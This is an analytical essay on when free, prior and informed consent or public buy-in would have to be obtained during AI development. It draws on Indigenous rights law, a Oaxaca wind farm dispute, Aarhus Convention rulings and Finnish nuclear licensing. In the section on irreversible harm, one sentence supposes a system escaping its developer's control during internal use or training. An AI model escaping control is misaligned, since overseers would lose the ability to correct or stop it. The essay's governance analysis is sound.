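# When "prior" consent would have to be obtained during AI development

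## What "prior" means, and the stages at which AI is developed

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a standard in international human rights law under which an Indigenous people may accept or refuse a project that affects its lands, resources or culture. The people decides in advance, without coercion and with full information about the project. Governments, development banks and companies have applied the standard mainly to mines, dams, plantations and power projects.

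Two groups have recently applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Indigenous organisations want developers to obtain their consent for AI systems that draw on their languages, knowledge, land and water. The signatories of a 2025 public statement want "strong public buy-in" before anyone develops AI that outperforms humans. This demand is looser, but it also puts agreement before the project. Neither group has published a timeline showing which step of AI development the agreement must precede, and no official guideline seems to contain one. Anyone who wants such a timeline has to build it by analogy with land projects, which requires knowing what "prior" means for those projects.

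### Consent and consultation

FPIC derives from self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status and path of development. In *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, traced the idea to decolonisation, when subjected nations claimed control over their resources and the freedom to refuse or accept plans that affected them. It also traced the idea to the law against racial discrimination. Doctrines of conquest had treated Indigenous peoples as inferior and unable to own land. In 1997, the UN committee on racial discrimination called on states to take no decision directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights without their informed consent.

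The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, turned this into rules. Two of its articles matter most for timing. Under Article 19, a state must consult the peoples concerned in good faith, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their consent before it adopts and implements laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Under Article 32, it must do the same before it approves any project affecting their lands, territories or other resources. Other articles cover relocation, cultural property and the storage of hazardous materials. Unlike the Declaration, the older Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO) is a treaty and binds the states that have ratified it, but it puts more emphasis on consultation than on consent.

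Consultation is different from consent, though governments sometimes present it as consent. A government consults when it explains a proposal, listens, and negotiates to reach agreement, but it can do all of this without reaching agreement. It has consent only when the people concerned explicitly agree, and their agreement is free, prior and informed. The Expert Mechanism was concerned by a case in Norway, where the Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of a decision the Parliament had not consented to. The Expert Mechanism feared that using participation this way would give Indigenous peoples a reason not to take part.

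The consequences of a refusal are less settled. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, holds in *What is Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)?* that consent includes the right to say no, or yes with conditions. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples disliked arguments over whether this amounts to a "veto", and wrote that a state or company that goes ahead after a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and risks being taken to court. The state would then carry the burden of proof, and a merely commercial purpose would not be enough. The Expert Mechanism's study also describes a sliding scale, on which a measure with a significant, direct impact on a people's life or land requires consent, while a lesser one may call only for consultation.

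### Taking "prior" apart

UN bodies commonly say that consent must be sought "sufficiently in advance of any authorization or commencement of activities". Authorisation is a decision, by an official or a company, that allows a project or one of its phases to go ahead, and commencement is the start of the work. Because the formula joins the two with "or", consent obtained after a permit is issued is late even if work has not started. Similarly, Convention 169 requires governments to consult before they undertake or permit any programme to explore for minerals or exploit them, so the duty covers prospecting as well as mining. Courts have also enforced the authorisation requirement. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Belize found that the government had acted unlawfully by granting concessions and permissions without first obtaining consent.

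The word "sufficiently" adds a requirement for enough time. In paragraph 21 of its study, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples wrote that peoples should have long enough to absorb and analyse the information and then follow their own decision-making process, however slow it is. It also wrote that consent must come before any other decision that allows a proposal to proceed, and that the talks leading to consent should take place during the conceptualisation and design phases, before anyone has settled the crucial details.

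Paragraph 43 extends the rule beyond the start of the project. A general statement of consent fails the standard if, for example, it does not expressly acknowledge the different phases of development or the full scope of the project. Consent must be "ongoing", with occasions for review and renewal that the parties agree on. "Prior" consent is therefore needed before the project begins and again before each phase.

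The Expert Mechanism also held that informed consent requires knowledge of a project's nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope, along with assessments of its social, environmental and cultural impact. These assessments cannot be completed while the project is still an idea. A people that decides at the conceptual phase therefore lacks much of this information, but if it waits for the full assessment, the engineers will have settled most of the details. Phased consent seems to resolve this conflict. A people would consent separately to studying the idea, to the design and to the building, each time based on what the parties know by then. The Expert Mechanism did not spell out this reconciliation, though it is hard to see how its two paragraphs fit together otherwise. It did acknowledge that the many existing guidelines are often imprecise about when consultation should begin.

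### One wind farm through five stages

The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment, in *Incorporating Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC) into Investment Approval Processes*, breaks the approval of a land investment into five stages and advises governments to build consent and consultation into every one:

1. setting the country's investment policy and deciding which investors to court
2. a first check on investors who have declared an interest
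3. talks with the communities, alongside studies of the likely effects
4. the bargaining over the contract, the permits and the final go-ahead
5. the years in which the project runs

The Energía Eólica del Sur wind farm in Oaxaca, southern Mexico, went through roughly these stages, but in a different order.

At the first stage, a government decides what sort of investment it wants and where. Oaxaca had already chosen wind, and a consultation about one more farm could hardly reopen that decision. Mexico News Daily (2019) counted 28 wind farms in the state, all on the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, and EcoAméricas reported that some residents had grown tired of the rapid expansion.

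The company had already planned the project for another site when it reached the Zapotec people of Juchitán in the second stage, in which officials screen the investor and the site. According to Global Issues' *Native Communities in Mexico Demand to be Consulted on Wind Farms* (2015), the company first tried to build at San Dionisio del Mar, on the coast, under the name Mareña Renovables. Court verdicts in favour of the communities there stalled that plan from 2013, and the company moved to Juchitán. The capacity was 396 megawatts at both sites, which suggests that the company had made its main design decision before it arrived.

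The authorities issued four authorisations before the consultation with the Zapotec community ended, the first of them some four months before the consultation was announced. *Estándares internacionales sobre el derecho a la consulta previa* (2016), a court brief that the Due Process of Law Foundation (DPLF) filed with other organisations in support of the Zapotec side, gives the dates. The environment ministry gave the project a conditional environmental authorisation on 20 June 2014, and the state and federal governments announced the consultation in October. While it ran, the energy regulator issued the generating permit, on 15 January 2015, and the environment ministry approved two changes in the use of forest land, on 23 February and 9 April. The consultation ended in July. Under the official protocol, as summarised in a bulletin from Mexico's foreign ministry (SRE), the Zapotec were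 to receive "prior and sufficient" information.

The fifth stage took place largely in court. A judge suspended the project in September 2015 over doubts about the consultation. Mexico News Daily reported that the Supreme Court first ordered a temporary halt and later let the project go ahead. Desinformémonos, a Mexican activist outlet, wrote that the court had rejected several challenges to the consultation in the year before the wind farm opened. The farm opened in May 2019 with 132 turbines.

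The deadline for consent depended on the meaning of "prior". The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples would have wanted talks to begin before the design, and so no later than when the company was looking for a new site. If consent had to come before authorisation, the deadline was 20 June 2014. If it only had to come before construction, the deadline was the day building began, and the Zapotec plaintiffs argued that even this was before the consultation. DPLF argued that a court should not simply order the authorities to repeat the consultation, since that would leave the underlying violation intact. The Supreme Court's final position suggests that a finished consultation can carry considerable weight even if it was held late.

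### The stages of AI development

AI development is less tied to a fixed site than the wind farm was, and it has fewer numbered, dated permits. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts little by little until the model does well on examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers measure compute, the computing work that goes into a model, by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP). Development falls into seven stages.

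| Stage | Decisions | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme | The goal, the budget, the line of research | Founders, boards and investors; governments where they fund national programmes |
| Computing build-out | Sites for data centres, number of chips, sources of power and water | AI and cloud companies and their lenders; public authorities that grant land, water and grid permits |
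| First large training run | Which data go in, how large the model is, how much compute to spend | Company leadership and heads of research |
| Post-training | Which tasks to reward, which behaviour to discourage, which tools the model learns to use | Research and safety teams |
| Internal use | Which staff and automated processes may run the model, with what permissions and after what tests | Management and security staff |
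| Release | Whether outsiders get access, through a service or by publication of the weights, and with what limits | Company leadership, sometimes after outside testing |
| Later upgrades | Further training, new tools, longer running time, wider permissions | Research and product teams |

In the first large training run, the model typically learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and, by doing so, picks up general abilities. This run takes a great deal of compute and has a clear beginning and end. Engineers collect and filter the text and images before it starts, so consent to the use of somebody's language or stories has to come sooner than consent to the run.

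Post-training is more spread out than the first training run. Developers train the model further, often with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for success on tasks. They can do this many times, and each round may make the model more capable without any single decision that looks like the start of a project. Later upgrades also lack a clear starting point. For example, giving a released model a web browser, or letting it work for hours instead of minutes, changes what the system can do, possibly without a change of name.

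A developer uses a model internally before releasing it, sometimes for months, and during that time only its own staff can run the model. They may use it to write code for its successor. The developer can then release the model as a service, which it can switch off later, or publish the weights, which it cannot recall. The Expert Mechanism lists reversibility among the things a people must know about before it decides.

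An AI equivalent of 20 June 2014 is hard to identify for two reasons. First, public authorities are involved mainly in the computing build-out, because a data centre needs land, water and electricity. At most other stages, the authorisation is a decision inside a company, which outsiders may learn of late or never. DPLF could cite permit numbers, but a community asking when a company approved a training run would usually have no comparable record. Second, the stages overlap. While one model is in post-training, the same company may be building data centres for the next, and lessons from one release inform research for another. The table gives the order for a single model, but a company takes several models through these stages at once.

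### Where Indigenous organisations already claim consent

Indigenous peoples need no analogy to claim free, prior and informed consent, because the standard exists for them. In July 2026 the Expert Mechanism held a panel in Geneva on Indigenous peoples and AI. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, in *EMRIP19* (2026), asked states, the UN and technology companies to obtain this consent "in the development and application" of AI. The Caucus added that consent cannot be reduced to ticking a box on terms that many in its communities may not have read, because the knowledge is collective and the decision must follow customary law and collective procedures.

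Other speakers were more exact about timing, according to an automatic, unofficial transcript of the session published by the United Nations. A Philippine commissioner speaking for the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions wanted Indigenous peoples involved from the earliest stages of design, data collection and governance, not just consulted once the technology exists. The speaker for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, wanted FPIC to enter technical design even earlier, when technical standards are drafted, rather than years later after a dispute. The agency's member states are considering guidelines for identifying human rights risks before anyone builds a system. A member of the Sami Parliament's executive council in Norway asked for respect for Indigenous rights, including consent, throughout the life of AI systems.

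*Ensuring Indigenous Peoples' rights in the age of AI*, by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), notes that the General Assembly resolved in 2024 that states must respect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It also notes that in 2025 the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues recommended the meaningful inclusion of Indigenous peoples in AI development, governance and application. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data*, a 2025 draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, discusses FPIC for data and the impact of AI.

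It is too late to obtain prior consent for the data already collected for many existing models. ICT's *Indigenous land defenders are being killed and AI is scraping their knowledge* describes a study, presented at the Permanent Forum, that found generative AI systems frequently take medicinal knowledge, traditional stories and cultural motifs from the internet without consent.

Claims about building computing infrastructure look most like ordinary FPIC claims. According to Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026), experts at the Permanent Forum's 2026 session urged governments to prevent land-grabbing, water exploitation and mining linked to data centres and their energy supply. At the Geneva panel, the International Indian Treaty Council objected to an AI centre that it said Alberta and Meta plan to build near Edmonton. The Council said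 the centre will use more than 7 billion litres of water a year and that nobody has obtained the consent of the treaty nations it will affect. It backed a moratorium on new data centres until governments can deal with the dangers to health and land.

These are mostly short spoken statements by advocates and officials, and they do not bind companies. The speakers agree that consent is due early and does not lapse at launch. They say less about the stages in the middle of the table, and none of them singles out a training run, a round of post-training or an upgrade as a point that developers may not pass without consent. Their main concerns are the use of communities' knowledge and language in AI systems, the effects on their territory and water, and surveillance. Few of these claims would apply to a company that doubled a model's abilities with no new Indigenous data and no new data centre,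 unless "development" or "the entire life" covers that step. The Caucus asked the Expert Mechanism for specific guidance on AI, which may settle the question.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand that does concern capability comes from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a signed public declaration launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building it in the coming decade.

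The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. On 26 July 2026 the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Other published counts differ.

A US poll accompanied the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reported that 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73% supported robust regulation, and 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. (This is the institute's launch release, although its website now dates it March 2026.) Hardin reported the answers but not the wording of the questions, so it is hard to tell how much the phrasing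 influenced the answers. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, turned the first figure into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, because the 95% would include anyone with no opinion and anyone who would like a race with rules. The 64% figure bears on the first condition, scientific agreement. None of the three figures measures whether people would accept superintelligence once scientists called it safe, which is what buy-in would have to mean.

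The statement calls for a prohibition on development, so public buy-in obtained after training but before release would come too late. It is unclear when development of superintelligence begins, because the definition describes a result and gives no starting point. Hardin's release adds to the uncertainty by referring to "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement refers to "essentially all". A system could meet the first threshold well before the second. The statement also doesn't specify who the public is, who would measure its buy-in, or whether consent given once would remain valid. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples would not accept such one-time consent for a mine.

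Signing the statement is not evidence of a view on consent, either. Stuart Russell, one of the AI researchers who signed, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Bengio and Hardin are better sources for the second condition. Bengio said that the public should have a much stronger say, and Hardin complained in a release about development without "broad public consent".

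### Whether the standard can stretch this far

Treating public buy-in as a kind of FPIC faces a serious objection. According to the Expert Mechanism, FPIC is a collective right that a people holds. Individual members cannot exercise it, and individualising it would defeat its purpose. The UN Global Compact, the UN's initiative for responsible business, classes FPIC among special protections that go beyond the rights of other communities. Kazemi and Mebratu-Tsegaye (2020), in *Free, prior and informed consent*, stress that Indigenous movements fought hard to win international recognition of FPIC, as part of a broader pursuit of territorial, cultural and self-governance rights.

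Applying free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) more widely could weaken it. If everybody holds FPIC over AI, the term may come to mean a favourable opinion poll, and a government could then answer a people's refusal by pointing to the majority's approval. That would defeat much of the right's purpose, which is to protect peoples whom majorities have outvoted or ignored.

Defenders of wider use can cite precedents for extending FPIC beyond Indigenous peoples. Some corporate standards for farm and forest supply chains define all four words of FPIC for Indigenous peoples and local communities together, and the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment writes of participation by "Indigenous and other affected communities". These precedents cover groups such as a village beside a plantation, which has identifiable members, a location and usually some way of speaking for itself. They could support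 extending FPIC to the neighbours of a data centre, but not to all of humanity, because the public that would live with superintelligence has no representative institution that could consent on its behalf.

The objection does not prevent a legislature from applying FPIC's timing rules to the general public under another name, while reserving FPIC itself for the peoples who hold that right. The rules would require agreement before authorisation, a fresh decision at each phase, and a date for review. Where both requirements apply, the general public's agreement could not replace the consent of those peoples. A province-wide vote in favour of the centre near Edmonton, for example, would not settle whether the treaty nations had consented to it.

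## Choosing the decision that consent must come before

A rule that consent must be "prior" has no effect until somebody names the event that consent must precede. The Zapotec consultation on the Oaxaca wind farm ended about a year after the first permit but nearly four years before the farm opened, so whether it counts as prior depends on the event chosen. Three events are plausible choices, and each gives a different test of whether consent came in time.

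- Under the authorisation test, consent must come before anyone with the power to approve the project approves it.
- Under the refusal test, consent must come while a refusal would still stop the project in practice.
- Under the harm test, consent must come before the project does damage that nobody can undo.

The usual formula for free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which refers to "authorization or commencement", requires consent before a project is authorised, or at the latest before work starts. But refusal can become impossible before either event. A minister who has promised investors a mine, for example, may have ruled out refusal long before signing the permit.

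### Authorisation where nobody needs a permit

The authorisation test works well where the law forbids a developer to start without a permit. EU law on environmental assessment contains a precise version. Under the directive at issue in the European Court of Justice's *Wells* (2004), "development consent" means the decision of the competent authority that entitles the developer to proceed. This consent comes from an authority, not from the public. To find the deadline, a court identifies that decision and its date.

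Most AI training needs no licence, so a company has the right to proceed from the outset. For such training, the authorisation test taken literally leads to the absurd result that consent can never come too late, because there is no authorisation it must precede.

One option is to require consent before the company's own approval of a training run, but the company controls the date of that approval and need not publish it. Smaller steps may have no formal approval, and some of them matter a great deal. In post-training, for example, developers teach a model the values and rules it should follow. Frazier (2026) points out in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that leading companies wrote the documents setting out these values and rules without formal democratic oversight. He proposes that a randomly selected council of 100 citizens choose three such documents, and that the US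 government buy only from companies that adopt one. This would create a public decision where none exists, but a company could ignore it by giving up federal contracts, and the council would choose how models behave rather than whether anyone builds them.

A legislature could also create the missing decision by requiring a licence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* implies something similar. If a prohibition stands until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in, lifting it is an authorisation, and the buy-in has to come first. This is probably the clearest use of the authorisation test for AI, but it only works if officials can tell which projects the prohibition covers.

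### A project with no first day

It is clear when quarrying starts, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't specify when its development starts. Suppose a company trains five models in succession and the fifth meets the definition. In hindsight, all five runs were part of developing superintelligence. But at the time of the first run, an official relying only on the definition could not have distinguished it from work on an ordinary product.

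In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, interprets its prohibition as a rule about individual actions. On this reading, nobody may take an action that has a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, at least under anything like present conditions. thezvi was writing about the scope of the ban, not about whose agreement could lift it, but the same reading would put the consent point just before the first such action.

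This makes the date depend on a forecast about the next step. Somebody has to make the forecast and decide how large a chance is "substantial", and the developer has an incentive to estimate low. The reading also leaves out the earlier steps that made the last one easy and tempting.

People disagree about how soon the prohibition would begin to affect ordinary work. thezvi noted that the statement's loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view any reasonable implementation would barely affect AI development in that time. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose objections thezvi discusses, could not see how existing research could proceed in practice under a ban that lasts until somebody proves safety. Max Tegmark, president of the institute behind the statement, answered that reformers could demand a ban on child labour without first defining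 "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, which seems right. Tegmark's answer is a fair defence of the campaign, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular training run needs consent.

A regulator could instead treat a project as starting when the developer declares that it aims to build superintelligence. Consent would then have to come before any design work. This rule would also encourage companies to stop announcing the aim.

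### While refusal is still possible

The refusal test has the most developed case law because of one clause in the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information, participation and access to courts. Article 6(4) requires each state to provide for early public participation "when all options are open" (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*, 2005). Article 7 extends the clause to plans and programmes, so it can apply before there is an individual project to permit.

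The Convention gives the public a right to take part, but not a right to consent. Under Article 6(8) the authority must take "due account" of the outcome. The treaty's Compliance Committee, which reviews complaints against states, found in a Spanish case that this gives the public no veto and that a project doesn't always need the acceptance of the people living near it. The treaty is useful here only for its timing, which carries over easily because people need open options even more to refuse than to comment usefully. The power to refuse also changes the talks themselves. *Development projects and indigenous peoples' land* (Barelli, 2015) notes, in discussing FPIC, that joining a consultation knowing that one might reject the project is very different from joining it knowing that one can hardly affect the outcome.

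*Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the Committee's findings on when options stop being open. These options include not going ahead with the project, known as the zero option. In a French case, the Committee held that the authority must be free, formally and informally, to reject an application entirely. A legal power to refuse isn't enough if authorities in that country hardly ever use it in comparable cases.

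The Committee has also considered how earlier commitments limit later choices. The Dutch government agreed in 2006 that a nuclear power plant would close in 2033. By the time the public could comment on the corresponding licence amendment, the authorities could refuse the amendment only on grounds of nuclear safety, so whether the plant should keep running was no longer open. In a case about two reactors at Mochovce in Slovakia, the Committee doubted that public participation at the operating permit stage could be enough. It reasoned that once a plant is built, political and commercial pressure and the wish for legal certainty in effect end any discussion of whether to build it, or with what technology.

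The problems were subtler with a power line in Lithuania. The government had settled the border crossing in talks with a neighbouring state before the public procedure was over. The public notice and brochures described only an overhead line. An underground cable was still legally possible, but the Committee found that options must also be visibly open to the public. It added that funding agreements must not rule out proper consideration of the alternatives.

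However, the Committee accepts that authorities may have a preferred option and promote it without ruling out the alternatives. When a Dutch municipality decided "in principle" to cooperate with the developer of a wind park, the Committee considered that the province could still leave the site out of its plans. In a Czech case, the Committee accepted an environmental assessment that left the choice of reactor design open, provided that the public could take part again when the exact designs were under consideration.

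Anyone judging a request for consent to an AI project can ask the same questions, even though AI projects have no Compliance Committee. Has the company ever dropped a project at this stage because outsiders objected? Has it signed contracts for chips or power that make sense only if the training run goes ahead? Can the people whose consent it seeks object to the project's purpose, or only to its safety measures? Does the company describe the model as something it plans to build or as something that will be built?

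The analogy with power plants is weaker for data centres than for finished models. A reactor has no other use, so refusing an operating permit destroys its value. A data centre can train a different model or rent out its chips, so the public might still have a real chance to refuse a particular training run after the centre is built. A finished model is more like the reactor. The developer has already spent the money, running the model costs little by comparison, and all the revenue is still to come. If the question of consent first arises at release, the pressure the Committee described at Mochovce applies almost unchanged, although shelving a model requires no demolition.

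Ball argued that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became technically possible. If he is right, a public that refuses one company's project keeps the zero option for that project but not for the technology. The Aarhus clause concerns the proposed activity, so the refusal would still count as real under it. But people may reasonably feel that it isn't real, and a vote under those conditions would be a poor measure of what they want.

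### Consent given in stages

Large projects usually need several approvals, so someone has to decide which one sets the deadline. *Wells* is the leading EU case on this question.

Delena Wells bought a house in 1984 on a road between the two halves of Conygar Quarry in England. The quarry had a mining permission from 1947 but had long been dormant. A 1991 Act required the owners of such old permissions to register them and obtain new planning conditions, or lose the right to dig. The local planning authority set conditions in 1994, and the owners appealed. In 1997 the Secretary of State imposed 54 conditions and left some matters to the planning authority, which approved them in 1999. Nobody at any stage examined whether the quarry needed an environmental assessment.

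The European Court of Justice held that the new decisions together were a new consent, because without them there would have been no right to work the quarry, and because they had replaced the substance of the old permission as well as its terms. It rejected the British government's argument that the principal consent was decades old and that everything since was detailed regulation.

The Court then held that where a principal decision sets parameters that an implementing decision cannot go beyond, the authority must identify and assess the project's effects at the time of the principal decision. It may leave an effect to the implementing stage only if the effect cannot be identified earlier. In a later judgment, the European Court of Justice held that if likely significant effects become apparent only during the second stage, the authority must carry out the assessment at that stage.

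*Wells* is about assessments by officials, so using it to decide when the public must consent is an analogy. The analogy is helpful because *Wells* sorts effects by when people could have known about them. If the principal decision is the approval of a large training run, the developer already knows roughly how much electricity and water the run will use and whose writing is in the data, so consent on those matters must come before the approval. But developers often find out what a model can do by testing it afterwards, and under the *Wells* rule consent on newly discovered abilities could properly come later.

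A later decision, however, counts as an implementing decision only if it cannot go beyond the parameters that the principal decision set. Post-training or new tools can take a model well beyond anything the managers had in mind when they approved the run. Such an upgrade resembles the new conditions at Conygar Quarry and would need its own consent.

If unknown effects can be dealt with later, developers also have an incentive not to look for them. The Court's wording guards against this by requiring that an effect could not have been identified, not just that nobody identified it. But it would be difficult, particularly for outsiders, to prove that a company could have foreseen an ability it never tested for.

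The Aarhus Committee took a similar position. States have some discretion over which options to discuss at which stage, and later stages may take earlier choices as given, but only if the public took part in those choices. In an Albanian case, the authorities had approved an activity at a particular location without involving the public, and the Committee held that participation in later stages could under no circumstances make up for this.

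### Finland's early decision on nuclear plants

Finland decides whether to build a nuclear plant before the detailed engineering review. According to World Nuclear News' *Finnish working group calls for reform of nuclear legislation*, the existing law requires the government to first adopt a resolution, called the decision-in-principle, on whether the plant serves the overall interest of society. Parliament can accept or reject it. Licences for construction, operation and eventually decommissioning follow.

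World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation* reports that the government sent Parliament a bill for a new Nuclear Energy Act on 12 March 2026, which would change this arrangement. The decision-in-principle would become more general, and the government would make it alone, except that the economy ministry would decide for power plants of up to 50 megawatts of thermal output. Parliament would receive the government's decision as a report. Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law*, written about an earlier draft, says that Parliament would no longer vote on such decisions.

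Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, passed the new Act by 126 votes to 61 on 17 June 2026 (Eduskunta, *Punkt i protokollet PR 69/2026 rd*, 2026). An Eduskunta committee report gives 1 January 2027 as the intended starting date. Until then, the old Act, in force since March 1988, applies.

When it presented the bill to the Eduskunta, the government argued that judging society's interest early, and leaving the construction licence and technical control to the nuclear safety authority later, would make licensing smoother without lowering safety. Opponents wanted the Eduskunta to keep the decision on large reactors. *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd* (2026) records one of them arguing that such far-reaching projects need the democratic backing and public acceptance that a parliamentary decision gives.

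The Finnish model is attractive for AI because it doesn't need a finished design. A parliament could decide whether it wants anyone in its country to build superintelligence without knowing which company would do it or how, much as the Eduskunta could decide on a reactor before the engineers had settled the details. That would partly solve the problem of projects with no clear start, because parliament could decide on that kind of project before any of them existed.

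The reform also shows why timing alone is not enough. The decision-in-principle still comes early, but the elected body that could say no loses its vote. Because the later stages concern safety, an objection to the plant's purpose can succeed only at the beginning, much as in the Dutch licence case. An early decision also has to come before the developer has spent much, because money already committed influences whoever decides, as the Committee feared in Lithuania.

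### Before harm that nobody can undo

The harm test allows consent to come later than the other two tests do, which makes it attractive to developers. It sets several deadlines for AI, because different harms become permanent at different times.

Consent to use a community's sacred stories must come before a company collects them, or at the latest before it trains on them, because the company can delete its copy of a text but cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it. Consent to publish a model's weights must come before publication. The deadline is more flexible for a model offered as a service, since the company can switch it off, but doing so does not reverse a fraud or an attack that somebody has already carried out with its help. If the worry is a system that could escape its developer's control, the deadline might fall before release, during internal use or even during training,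 and nobody can say exactly when.

The Aarhus Convention uses something like a harm test for one technology, genetically modified organisms. Article 6(11) extends public participation, as far as feasible and appropriate, to decisions on deliberately releasing these organisms into the environment, which come after a laboratory has made them. The rule is reasonable if laboratories contain their organisms, and an equivalent rule for AI would be reasonable to the extent that companies can contain their models.

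The main problem with the test is that people have to predict when the harm will happen. If they predict too late a date, they discover the mistake only after the harm, when consent can no longer be prior. The test works better as an outer limit, after which consent cannot be timely, than as the deadline.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The refusal test tends to place consent near the start of a project, while the harm test allows it to come near the end. Both have drawbacks, for a reason that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but people cannot yet foresee why they should change it. By the time its harms are plain, it has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought that the car's most serious problem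 was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

People voting early on AI might therefore act on fears that prove trivial and miss the danger that matters. If they voted late, they would be well informed, but their vote might change nothing.

The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Governments did eventually take lead out of petrol, so late control can work, though in that case it came decades after lead had become standard. Some effects can also be known early, as when the neighbours of a data centre learn its water demand before construction starts. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could easily correct after finding a mistake, rather than wait for better forecasts, which he thought would mostly fail. For phased consent, that suggests making sure that a refusal at the second stage can still take effect.

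### When a first phase is worth agreeing to

An invented example shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose a project gains 100 with probability 0.7 and loses 400 with probability 0.3. Agreeing to it outright is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50 on average. Refusing is worth 0, so people who care about the average result should refuse.

Now suppose that a first phase costs 10 and reveals whether the project is good or bad. If it is good, it goes ahead. If it is bad, those who agreed to the first phase try to stop it, and they succeed with probability *q*. They still bear the loss of 400 whenever they fail. Starting the first phase is therefore worth

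0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × (1 − *q*) × 400 − 10 = 60 − 120(1 − *q*).

This is positive only if *q* is greater than 0.5. People who should refuse the whole project should therefore accept its first phase if the way to stop is more reliable than that, and refuse it otherwise, even though the first phase costs only 10 and answers the question completely. The required reliability rises quickly with the size of the loss, as the last column shows.

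| Chance of stopping a bad project (*q*) | Value of starting if the loss is 400 | Value of starting if the loss is 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | −1,140 |
| 0.25 | −30 | −840 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −540 |
| 0.75 | 30 | −240 |
| 0.95 | 54 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |

At *q* = 0, the phased project is worth 10 less than outright agreement, because the people have used up resources to learn that they are in trouble.

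Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out a version of it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain. Developing the land now gives up the chance to choose between development and preservation later. They showed that a planner, even one indifferent to risk, should count this loss against development.

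Their argument is often a reason to wait, whereas the invented example gives a reason to begin, because in the example people can learn only by starting. If they could learn by waiting, say because researchers elsewhere settle the safety question with no loss to them, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, more than the first phase is worth at any value of *q*. If the delay reduced the gain from 100 to 80, waiting would be worth 56, and starting would beat it only if *q* exceeded about 0.97. So a developer who asks for consent to a first phase has to show that people will learn something from the phase that nobody could find out more safely, and that someone can stop what follows. For superintelligence, much depends on whether scientists can establish that a system would be controllable without first building something close to it.

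In an AI project, *q* depends on four things going right. The tests must detect the danger, the people who were promised a second decision must have the power to say no, the company must obey them, and the model must not have left the company's control in the meantime, for instance because its weights were stolen. If each of these has a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, *q* is about 0.41 and the first phase in the example is not worth starting. Raising each probability to 0.9 makes *q* about 0.66, which is enough to make the first phase worth starting. All of these probabilities are hard to measure, and *q* is even lower if the first phase can itself cause the harm.

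The calculation can show people whether a phased agreement would be wise, but it doesn't entitle anyone else to proceed without asking them. They may refuse even at *q* = 1, for reasons unrelated to averages. The calculation also treats gains and losses as if they fell on the same people. Suppose instead that a project's neighbours receive 20 of the 100 if it succeeds and bear the entire loss if it fails, while the company receives the other 80 and pays for the first phase. The neighbours should then agree to start only if *q* is above roughly 0.88. The company expects to gain 46 whatever *q* is, so it would start even if there were no way to stop. Its own estimate of *q* therefore deserves little weight.

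## Consent before a research programme or a computing build-out

The earliest anyone could ask for consent to an AI project is when its founders or funders choose its aim, before they hire researchers or order chips. A refusal disrupts the least then, because nobody's salary or loan depends on the answer yet. Oxfam Australia's *Guide to Free Prior and Informed Consent* (Hill, Lillywhite and Simon, 2010), written for communities facing dams, mines and logging, sets the deadline about as early, before a government allocates land to a particular use.

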